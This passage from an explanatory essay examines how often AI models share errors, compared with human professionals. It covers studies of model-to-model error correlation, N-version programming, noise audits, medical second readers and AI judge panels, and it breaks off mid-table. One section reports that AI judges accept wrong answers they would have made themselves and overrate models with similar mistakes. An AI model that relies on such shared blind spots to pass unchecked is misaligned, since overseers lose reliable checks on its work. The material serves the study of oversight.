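In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured this division in Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3. The tasks included science questions, software bug fixes, and questions about safety, such as how an AI would respond to being disconnected. The models usually attempted each task at least 30 times, so the researchers could see which errors recurred.

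The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Some of this is because hard questions take longer. But when Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, the longer ones were much more erratic than the shorter ones, though about as accurate. They consider the result for long tasks their most robust.

The effect of model size varied with question difficulty. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors became more random or stayed about the same. The models date from 2025, and the method needs tasks with a clear right answer, so the results may not apply to newer models or to work where people can dispute the right answer.

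Averaging several answers reduces only the random part of the error. When the researchers averaged groups of answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the size of the group, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging 32 answers would remove about 97% of the random part. They note that averaging is impractical for an agent that takes irreversible actions.

An AI error is unlikely to stay both unpredictable and common to every copy of a model for long, though supporters of the stricter standard worry about both. If every copy misreads a certain kind of hospital bill, staff know which bills to check once someone has noticed, and the developer can try to correct the fault. Nobody can foresee a misreading that happens purely by chance, but a thousand clinics using the model won't all make it on the same day.

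The exception is a recurring error that nobody has found yet. GPT-5.2's mistake about whether 11000 has an odd or even number of 1s was unknown until Sato tested it. Such an error is a surprise the first time someone notices it, and by then it may have affected every user.

If long tasks make errors more random, the failures of agents that work for hours will be harder to predict individually, but the agents will be less likely to fail on the same cases. An organisation can use this difference to catch errors only if it can compare two runs before either has done anything irreversible.

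### Models from different companies

Different models can also share a recurring error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tests this with rough estimates of unknown quantities. The random parts of different answers were unrelated, but the average errors of two different models on the same question had a correlation of 0.83, or 0.6 to 0.7 when the researchers limited the influence of extreme questions. Errors were not clearly more alike within a model family than across families.

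Kim and colleagues studied how often more than 350 models give the same wrong answers. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both erred, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had nine wrong options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

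In a third test, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés suited 30 jobs, and people rated some of the same résumé-job pairs. The models' differences from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65, even between models from different companies. Some of that correlation may come from the human ratings, because an unusually harsh human rating makes every model look too generous.

Two models from the same company matched more often than two from different companies, by 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. Accuracy made more difference on HELM. The study's regression predicts that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would match about 74% of the time.

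One pair, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. A customer who bought one to check the other would have gained almost nothing.

Accurate models may give the same wrong answer more often because the questions they still miss are mainly those with one very tempting wrong option. Errors in the answer key would also make models match, since every model that knew the right answer would be marked wrong for the same answer. In the study of rough estimates, removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answer keys made little difference.

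Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a more refined measure. Like the measure that Geirhos and colleagues used, it shows how much of the gap between chance agreement and perfect agreement a pair covers:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Goel and colleagues changed how to count agreement between models. Their measure counts two different wrong answers as disagreement, whereas the older measure counted them as agreement because both were wrong. The new measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option. Suppose one model gives two options 49% and 51%, and another gives them 51% and 49%. Their first choices differ, but each model is split almost evenly between the options. If each picked an option at random using its own probabilities,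 they would agree about half the time, so the measure gives them an agreement of about 0.5 instead of zero.

Suppose two models each assign the right answer a probability of 80% on average, and every question has three wrong options. By chance, they would agree on the right answer 64% of the time and on a wrong one about 1.3% of the time, or 65.3% in total. If they actually agree 80% of the time, their agreement is 14.7 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 34.7, which gives a similarity of 0.42.

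The researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. Models in the more accurate bands made more similar mistakes.

More recent models also share many errors. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a hard multiple-choice test, the error correlation was 0.38 between models from different companies and 0.40 between models from the same company. On a mixture of easier tests, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.53. Using a model from another company therefore gave only slightly more independence than using a different model from the same company.

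Using a different model was much better than using a second copy of the same one. In another of Chen's experiments, repeated answers from the best model had an error correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 for different models of similar accuracy. At those correlations, if each system errs on 20% of cases, a second copy will repeat 84% of the first one's errors and a different model will repeat 54%. A system whose errors were independent of the first one's would repeat 20%.

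### Forecasts that miss in the same direction

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. By the effective-number formula, three forecasters with the average correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones. (The paper's own figure is about 1.3.)

The events had already happened, so some of the outcomes might have been in the models' training data. The study tested for this by removing 154 questions that all three models answered correctly with extreme confidence. The average correlation on the other 414 was 0.78, so leaked answers don't seem to explain the correlation. The test would miss questions whose outcomes only one or two of the models had learned in training.

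A bigger problem is how the study defines an error: the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Two forecasters who say 50% to every question will have identical errors, even if they work independently. Suppose instead that their forecasts vary independently at random, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and half the events happen. Their errors will still have a correlation of about 0.86, because the same outcome is subtracted from both forecasts. A correlation of 0.77 is therefore weak evidence that the models reason alike, though it does show that averaging the three models' forecasts would remove little of their error.

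The study also looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the Metaculus community's forecasts moved towards the models' predictions. But they also moved towards the truth, and after adjusting for that, the study found no statistically significant influence from the models.

That is only weak reassurance, because the test had a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Metaculus users are also unusually good forecasters who may not defer to a chatbot. Their combined forecasts had about half the error of the best model's forecasts, by the study's accuracy score.

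The influence may have run mostly from people to models. Before ChatGPT existed, the community already tended to overestimate the likelihood of events in the same subjects as the models did, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation is based on only five subjects, but it is consistent with models having learned some of their errors from what people wrote.

### How much of the overlap is due to difficulty

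Most of these figures use an independence baseline that ignores how hard each question is. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, by Nathanael Jo, Nikhil Garg and Manish Raghavan, shows how much this omission matters. The paper is partly a criticism of the study of 350 models, which Garg also worked on.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan used a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty, then uses both to calculate the model's chance of answering correctly. They applied it to every answer option separately, so that the expected level of agreement would also account for wrong options that attract nearly all models. They then checked whether models still agreed more than expected.

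On the same two leaderboards, most of the excess agreement disappeared. For some pairs of models, it went from strongly positive to slightly negative, meaning they agreed a little less than the baseline predicted. On this view, the models mostly fail together because some questions are hard.

The same paper shows that this method can miss shared failures when the models tested are too similar, because it infers a question's difficulty from how many models fail it. Suppose an analyst tests ten copies of one model, and all ten fail the same 100 questions out of 1,000. The method will rate those 100 questions as extremely hard and the other 900 as extremely easy, and this difference in difficulty will account for all of the copies' agreement. If the analyst adds other models that get half of the 100 right, the method will rate those questions as less hard, and difficulty will no longer fully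 explain the copies' shared failures.

When the researchers analysed real models from OpenAI alone, the excess correlation looked like random noise, but it appeared as they added models from other companies. They saw the same pattern with 40 closely related statistical models that predicted people's incomes.

They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement, so an analyst has to decide before looking at the results which kinds of agreement not to count as evidence of monoculture. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, they conclude that some monoculture is real, because the models fell into two groups that corresponded more closely to who had built them than to which subjects they were good at. On HELM, they can't tell whether the models are independent or too uniform for the method to work.

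Two other studies suggest that difficulty doesn't fully explain why models fail on the same cases, but neither is conclusive. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain why similarity rises with accuracy. It could still explain much of the similarity at any one level of accuracy. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured difficulty using a separate group of open models instead of inferring it from the models under study. On at least one test, which asked models to judge other models' answers, adjusting for difficulty barely changed the correlation between leading models from different companies. But the open models' errors were only weakly correlated (0.07) with the leading models' errors, so they may have been a poor guide to which questions are difficult for the leading models.

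It also matters who finds a question difficult. A baseline built from the models in Wunderlich's car wash test would classify that question as very hard and attribute the models' agreement to its difficulty, even though most people got it right. For an office that relies on its staff to recognise hard cases, the worst kind of shared failure is a case that looks easy to staff but that every model gets wrong, whichever baseline is used.

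AI systems can share errors without all rejecting the same people. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) examined 50 models on six prediction tasks, using four versions of the instructions. The models were similar but rarely all failed the same person. Even rewording a single model's instructions produced some variety.

In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for the same job. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had picked applicants at random and 75% if they had all used one model. Many of that 20% may have been unsuitable, though, and the firms would then have been right to reject them.

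### What a second system is worth

As with the assessors' shared errors, knowing why two systems fail together helps an organisation choose a remedy, but it doesn't change how often both will be wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the joint-failure formula for two systems with different error rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and an error correlation of *r*:

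*p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

If the two systems have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on five cases in 1,000. With a correlation of 0.4, both will be wrong on about 31, even if the correlation arises entirely because some cases are harder than others. The formula therefore requires the raw correlation, unadjusted for difficulty, as does the earlier calculation of how accurate two AI systems must be to replace two people.

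A model that is less similar to the one it checks may also be less accurate, so it is not always a better check. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge whether claims were true, and used two methods to read their judgments from their internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other, the correlation also fell, but that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

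The overlap between pairs of systems also reveals little about how often three or more fail together. Suppose three systems each make 30 errors, and every pair shares ten of them. If those ten are the same for every pair, all three systems fail together on ten cases. If each pair shares a different ten, at least one system is always right. The error rates and pairwise correlations are identical in both situations, but only in the second would a third system expose the errors that the first two share.

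Chen gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, from 21 developers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on how often pairs of models failed together predicted 2.1%. The best model got 16.4% of the problems wrong, and about a third of those were problems that every other model also got wrong. Seventeen problems is a small number, and faults in the automatic grading may account for some of them.

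Multiple-choice tests can hide cases where every system fails. Chen asked models 79 science questions in two forms. When the models could choose from a list of answers, every question was answered correctly by at least one model. When they had to write their own answers, all of them failed on the same ten questions. With dozens of models and only a few options, at least one model is likely to guess correctly. Most professional work doesn't come with a list of answers, so studies based on multiple-choice tests may underestimate how often every system fails. But systems that write their own answers have more ways to be wrong, so someone who compares those answers may notice that they differ.

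A vote among different models can also reduce accuracy if some are much weaker than others. In Chen's tests, majority votes among groups of three models were less accurate on average than the best model in the group, by 2 percentage points on easier questions and 10 on hard ones. When the models were similarly accurate, however, combining answers from three different models was 2.7 points more accurate on average than combining three answers from the best model.

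A buyer may be able to find models that share fewer errors without knowing any right answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, gave 38 models 100 open-ended prompts. They used a compression program to measure how much each pair's responses had in common, since texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. Pairs with less similar responses tended to give the same wrong answer less often on ten unrelated benchmarks, although the link was modest.

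Groups of five models chosen this way gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other groups of similar ability. They gave only slightly more right answers, so much of the gain probably came from cases where no answer won a majority. A manager could send those cases to a person.

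## How often professionals with the same training fail on the same cases

Shared errors among AI models are a disadvantage only if the people AI would replace share errors less often. The overlap in human errors is therefore worth measuring just as carefully, and software engineers measured it long before language models existed.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the programs vote on each answer. A wrong answer could win only if most of the programs failed on the same input, which would almost never happen if their failures were independent. The Airbus A310 already used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested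 whether separately written programs fail independently.

Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification, from which the researchers had removed ambiguities found in an earlier experiment. The students could use any textbook but could not discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 results differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

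Six of the programs never failed, the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs, and the average was about 700 failures in a million. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). They did so on 1,255. The gap was far larger for three or more programs, which should have failed together on less than one input but did so on 704. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

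The shared faults involved programs from both universities, although they might be expected mainly among students at the same one. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them, which gives the pair an error correlation of about 0.59. But of the 90 possible pairs of an imperfect Virginia program and an imperfect Irvine one, 54 never failed on the same input.

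Some of the students had made the same mistake. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which is either 0 or 180 degrees when the points line up. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not when a computer rounds the numbers. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that other programs failed together because of apparently different mistakes. Certain unusual inputs caused trouble in several parts of the problem, so two students' programs could fail on the same input for different reasons.

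About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may be partly responsible, because it could remove the slips that one person makes and leave the misconceptions that many people share. If so, reviewed professional work could contain a higher proportion of shared errors than a first draft.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method at UCLA, and several of his former students objected that the programmers had worked too casually. They argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the critics had never tested whether their own programs failed independently. The critics had counted identical faults, but programs can fail on the same inputs without having identical faults. The critics' specification was also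 64 pages long, compared with six for Knight and Leveson's, and prescribed the algorithms in detail, which left programmers little room to differ. A group led by NASA later tested 20 programs that teams had developed by a method much like the critics', and it also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

That seems to settle the narrow point, although all these studies used students. Experience may not make much difference. One Irvine programmer had worked professionally for more than ten years, but that person's program had failures correlated with those of a Virginia student with no professional experience.

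When three of the 27 programs voted, they still failed less often than one program alone, on an average of about 40 inputs in a million compared with 700. If their failures had been independent, the average would have been about one in a million. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of the research that followed, concludes that separately written versions clearly bring some gain but that experts disagree about how much.

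### Why uneven difficulty is enough

People can fail together without having anything in common except the job. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved this by considering, for each input, the share of all programmers whose programs would get it wrong. That share is the chance that one programmer picked at random fails on the input, and its square is the chance that two do. Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

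(average failure rate)² + variance of the failure rate across inputs.

If failures were independent, only the first term would remain. The second term is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee consider unlikely in most applications.

They illustrate this with two coins. Each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so someone who assumed independence would expect two tails on 25% of throws. The true figure is 26%, the average of 16% and 36%. The difference is small because the conditions are similar. It is much larger when a few cases are hard and the rest are easy, as with the assessors' 200 hard claims.

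The proof isn't specific to programmers and applies equally to doctors who read the same scans. It is also why *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* argues that researchers should allow for the difficulty of the cases before they conclude that AI models think alike.

The theory also shows how many extra workers can be needed when some cases are harder than others. In one invented example, the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000, but on a few inputs, up to 10% of programmers' programs fail. A majority vote would need 17 programs to get its failure rate below one in a billion, compared with five if the programs failed independently.

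When most professionals would misjudge a case, consulting more of them makes the majority decision more likely to be wrong. If 60% would misjudge it, a majority vote of three picked at random is wrong 65% of the time, and a majority vote of five is wrong 68% of the time.

### How much professionals disagree

Professionals can also give very different answers on the same case. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this scatter "noise" in their 2021 book *Noise*. An organisation can measure it with a noise audit, in which several people judge the same cases without conferring.

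One such audit took place at a large insurance company in 2015. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2021), 48 underwriters set premiums for realistic case summaries. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* reports that the median difference between two underwriters was 55%. For two claims adjusters, it was 43%. The difference is a percentage of the two quotes' average, so if one underwriter quotes $8,000, another might quote $14,000. When 828 executives in various industries were asked how much variation they expected in expert judgments, their median answer was 10%.

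Judges differ widely too. In a 1981 study, 208 US federal judges proposed sentences for 16 hypothetical cases, and they all agreed on a prison term in only three. The average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years on average, according to Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*. Kahneman told UBS that sentences for the same case could range from 15 days to 15 years.

Short hypothetical cases may exaggerate how much judges disagree, because judges have to imagine the missing details and nothing depends on their answers. *Noise in judicial decision‐making*, by Uhl and Pickett, avoids both problems by using a Polish examination that affected the careers of 232 judicial candidates. Each had six and a half hours to write a judgment based on the same court file of more than 100 pages. Some proposed a small fine for the defendant and others a long prison term. Thin case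 descriptions can't explain that result, though experienced judges might differ less than these candidates, who were at the start of their careers.

When one person decides each case, variation in professionals' judgments is a problem because the outcome depends on who gets the case. Errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. Sunstein says on a University of Chicago podcast that some doctors are too optimistic and send sick patients home while others order needless tests, and that these mistakes add up.

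But when several people judge the same case, averaging their judgments can partly cancel their errors. Suppose the right premium for a policy is $10,000. Underwriters' quotes for it average $10,500, with a standard deviation of $4,000, while an algorithm always quotes $12,000. The typical error (strictly, the root mean square) for one underwriter is about $4,030, about twice the algorithm's $2,000. If five underwriters work separately and the insurer averages their quotes, the typical error falls to about $1,860. Averaging removes most of the scatter but not the $500 by which underwriters quote too high on average. Averaging quotes from five copies of the algorithm would leave the error at $2,000, because every copy would quote $12,000.

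Few insurers would pay five underwriters to price one policy, so most offices have scattered judgments without the benefit of averaging them. That benefit also depends on people forming their opinions separately. Sunstein describes a meeting where the first two speakers enthusiastically favour opening an office in Singapore, and the others keep their doubts to themselves. If the doubters had spoken first, the same group might have decided against it. A second doctor who reads the first doctor's conclusion before looking at the scan may be influenced in the same way.

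Sunstein also says that algorithms have no noise because they give the same answer every time. That is true of a fixed scoring formula, but not of language models, whose answers can vary between runs.

Noise audits are good evidence that professionals don't all judge alike, but they can't show that professionals' errors are independent, because they compare judgments with each other rather than with the right answer. If every underwriter overlooked the same flood risk, their quotes could differ by 55% and still all be too low. Audits of judges are further limited because nobody can say what the correct sentence was.

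### What a second doctor is worth

In medicine, later tests often reveal the right answer, so researchers can check whether combining opinions improves accuracy. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2016) did this in *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments*, using more than 20,000 diagnoses by over 140 doctors, who had looked for breast cancer in mammograms or skin cancer in images of lesions. The doctors had judged the same cases separately, and the researchers combined their answers afterwards in simulated groups. Because the answers were real, they included any errors the doctors had in common, so the researchers didn't have to assume that the errors were unrelated.

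A group of doctors did better than its best member when the members were about equally accurate, but not when their accuracy differed too much. This held for groups of different sizes and for more than one way of combining the answers.

If three doctors make unrelated errors and each is right 90% of the time, a majority vote is right 97% of the time. If one is right 90% of the time and the other two only 60%, the vote is right 79% of the time, because the weaker two often outvote the best. For a vote to beat a doctor who is right 90% of the time, two equally accurate colleagues must each be right more than 75% of the time. But a hospital that doesn't know which of its doctors is best might still prefer the vote, since a doctor picked at random from the unequal group would be right only 70% of the time.

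In Swedish breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Gommers and colleagues compared this practice with AI-supported reading in a randomised trial of about 106,000 women (*The Lancet*, January 2026). In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. Most mammograms then went to one radiologist, and only those with the highest risk scores went to two.

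Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Interim results had shown 44% fewer readings. For most of the women, replacing the second radiologist with AI seems to have done no harm and probably some good. It is less certain whether the women were healthier as a result. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could have been due to chance.

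The trial had no group with one radiologist and no AI, so it can't show directly how much the second radiologist added, but it does suggest that the two readers' errors overlap a good deal. Together they missed 26.2% of cancers. If their errors were independent, each would have missed about 51% when reading alone, and screening radiologists generally do much better than that. So either radiologist alone would probably have missed many of these cancers. Some may have been too faint for anyone to see, or may not yet have formed when the women were screened, in which case no second reader, human or AI, could have found them.

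### A mistake that doctors taught for decades

A second opinion is unlikely to catch a mistake that most of a profession has learned. For much of the second half of the twentieth century, many doctors and childcare books advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, partly for fear that babies lying on their backs would choke on vomit. The advice was wrong, because babies who sleep on their fronts are more likely to die suddenly in their sleep.

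*Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues, 2005) found that studies available by 1970 already pointed to roughly three times the risk of sudden infant death for babies who slept on their fronts rather than their backs. It estimated that a systematic review of those studies at the time might have prevented more than 10,000 infant deaths in the UK and at least 50,000 across Europe, the United States and Australasia.

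The correction came in the 1980s, when researchers in several countries compared babies who had died with similar babies who had not, and again found that sleeping position made a large difference. In 1991 Britain began a national campaign to put babies to sleep on their backs, and the United States followed in 1994. The US rate of sudden infant death fell by about half over the decade.

A parent who asked three doctors in 1975 might well have heard the same wrong advice three times and felt reassured. Many careful, well-trained doctors gave it because they had been taught it, so their agreement was no evidence that it was right.

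### People and machines on the same task

To find out whether AI systems share more errors than people do, researchers have to give both the same cases. Geirhos and colleagues did this with image recognition, using the measure of agreement beyond chance described at the start. The networks of the time made very similar errors to one another, whatever their design. Two people also tended to fail on the same images, but the errors of a person and a network overlapped only slightly more than expected by chance.

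Some of the same researchers repeated the comparison with newer and larger networks in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021). The best networks now matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the distorted images. Training on far more data often also made a network's errors more like a person's, but a substantial gap remained. Most networks still agreed with one another about their wrong answers.

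For current language models, the closest comparison is a repeat of the missile experiment. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding tools from five sources, running 23 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

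| | Students | AI coding tools |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | about 700 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 127 | 115 |
| Average failures when three programs vote | about 40 | 131 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

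A single AI program failed about half as often as a single student program, but three AI programs voting together failed about three times as often as three student programs voting together. Voting cut the student programs' failures to about a seventeenth, but the AI programs' failures only to about a third.

Comparing 1,255 with 127 and 429 with 115 makes the AI programs look less alike than the students' programs. But that count treats an input on which two programs fail the same as one on which a dozen fail, and many of the AI programs failed on the same block of about 419 inputs. Of the 158 pairs of imperfect programs from different tools, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. No two of the students' imperfect programs could have done so, because each failed a different number of times.

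Most of the AI programs' shared failures came from one mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest one that contains them. When the points are almost in a straight line, the circle through them is far larger than the smallest one that would contain them. Programs in all three languages made this mistake, so asking for a different language didn't prevent it. Choosing a different tool could help, since none of the programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the entry tests failed.

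This is the best evidence here that AI systems duplicate one another's errors more than people do, but it comes from one small program, and Ron and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of software might give different results. The specification has been public for decades, so the models may have learned from some of the same discussions of it. The two studies also generated their test inputs differently, which affects how often a rare fault shows up. The human programmers were students, and according to Shape of Code, later experiments with human programmers found much lower error rates. Professionals' remaining errors might overlap more or less than students' did.

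Because humans and AI models make different errors, combining their answers can improve accuracy even when humans share many errors with each other and models do too. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined doctors' diagnoses of more than 2,000 written cases with those of five language models. Groups that included both doctors and models were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models, which the researchers attribute to doctors and models making different kinds of errors. The models date from 2023 and 2024. More accurate models would leave fewer errors for doctors to correct, and the doctors might then outvote the models when the models were right, as in the example of the unequal doctors.

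### Figures that cannot be compared

Many of the available figures for people and AI aren't comparable, though they appear to be. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* contrasts an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 that it cites for human forecasters. The human range comes from other research, not from people answering the 568 questions the models answered. The paper's scoring method makes even unrelated forecasters' errors look correlated, so people scored the same way on the same questions would probably also have a correlation well above 0.3.

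The noise audits measure how much professionals' answers differ, such as a 55% gap between two premiums, while the figures for AI models mostly measure whether two answers are both wrong. Converting one into the other would require knowing the right premium.

Even two error correlations calculated by the same formula may not be comparable, because the result depends on the choice of cases. The two assessors who err only on hard claims have an error correlation of about 0.5 across all 10,000 claims, but it would be zero on the 200 hard ones alone. So if AI models have a correlation of 0.4 on a hard mathematics test and two radiologists have the same correlation on routine scans, we can't tell which group is more alike. An employer who wants to know whether AI systems would share more errors than its staff has to test both on the same sample of its cases and mark their answers against the same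 key.

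## Whether one AI system can check another

A company can have one AI model do the work and another judge it. This is much faster than human review, and developers already use models to grade answers and choose examples for training new models. The judge often has no answer key, so it has to rely on what it learned in training. If the judge would have made the same mistake as the first model, it is likely to accept the wrong answer.

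### When the judge would have made the same mistake

Suppose a judge model answers 800 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly and a second model answers 700 correctly. The judge works out its own answer to each question and accepts the second model's answer if the two match. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 60 questions, and with three wrong options per question they would match on about 20 of those. Now suppose both are wrong on 160 questions and match on 60% of them, the average that Kim and colleagues found on one leaderboard. The judge will accept 96 wrong answers and reject 40 right answers to questions that it got wrong itself, so it will put the second model's accuracy at 75.6% instead of the true 70%.

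Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they scored models against another model's answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. The judge in the example would give a perfect model 80%.

Goel and colleagues had nine AI models judge whether 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions were right. The judge Qwen2.5-72B marked a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B right 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, however, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. All nine judges tended to give higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A judge from another company may therefore still be too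 lenient if it makes mistakes similar to those of the model it is checking.

Accepting a wrong answer is a more dangerous error than rejecting a right one, because a rejected answer at least gets a second look. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, found that in 60% to 65% of their errors, the three best judges had accepted a wrong answer.

A judge can sometimes recognise a mistake that it would have made, because checking an answer can be easier than finding one. Someone who can't solve a sudoku can still check a completed grid. But reviewing a decision about whether a policy covers a treatment takes much the same knowledge as making it.

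Asking a model to correct its own work can make its answers less accurate. When Begin and colleagues had a small model revise its answers over three rounds, its accuracy on questions about popular misconceptions fell from 76.4% to 67.2%.

### Panels of judges

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven model families as a panel. In the first test, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. By the effective-number formula, the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. On two other tests, the best member beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. When all nine models agreed on the first test, they were wrong about one time in eleven.

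Kohli's effective number for people on these tests is higher, between 4.0 and 5.8. But the scoring favours people, because any mistake that most of them made was counted as the right answer. The higher number therefore may not mean that people's errors are more independent.

Even strong AI judges often make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two responses 91% to 93% of the time. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding five small open models to a panel of six leading ones raised that equivalent from 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. However, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, while the three leading models alone were right 93.3% of the time. The mixed panel did best on a second, harder test.

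Changing the type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of judge, decision models. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

More sophisticated ways of combining judgments than voting have the same limit. In Begin and colleagues' prediction market, each copy of a model saw the current price and bet only if its confidence was higher than that price. This should have given the best-informed copies the most influence, but ten copies were still equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters.

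In separate runs with four small models from different developers, Begin and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. At 0.40, ten forecasters are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Giving each copy of a model a role, such as sceptic or subject expert, also lowered the correlation, from 0.60 to 0.44, without reducing accuracy. More randomness lowered it too, but at the highest setting accuracy fell from about 70% to 62%.

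### A million steps without an error

Repetition works far better when errors are mostly random. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a pile of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that errs on one move in 1,000 would make about 1,050 errors, and a single error can ruin the solution.

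MAKER gives every move to fresh runs of a small model, GPT-4.1-mini. Each run receives only the current position, the previous move and a standard strategy for the puzzle, so a long history can't cause errors. The run returns the next move and the resulting position. MAKER accepts an answer once it leads every other answer by three votes. It discards answers that are unusually long or in the wrong format, since these are signs that a run has gone wrong.

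If each run is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong runs give the same wrong answer (the worst case), the right answer will be the first to lead by *k* votes with probability

1 / (1 + [(1 − *p*)/*p*]ᵏ).

The table shows how often the vote picks the wrong answer.

| Chance that one run is right | Single run | Lead of three votes | Lead of eight votes |
|---|---|---|---|
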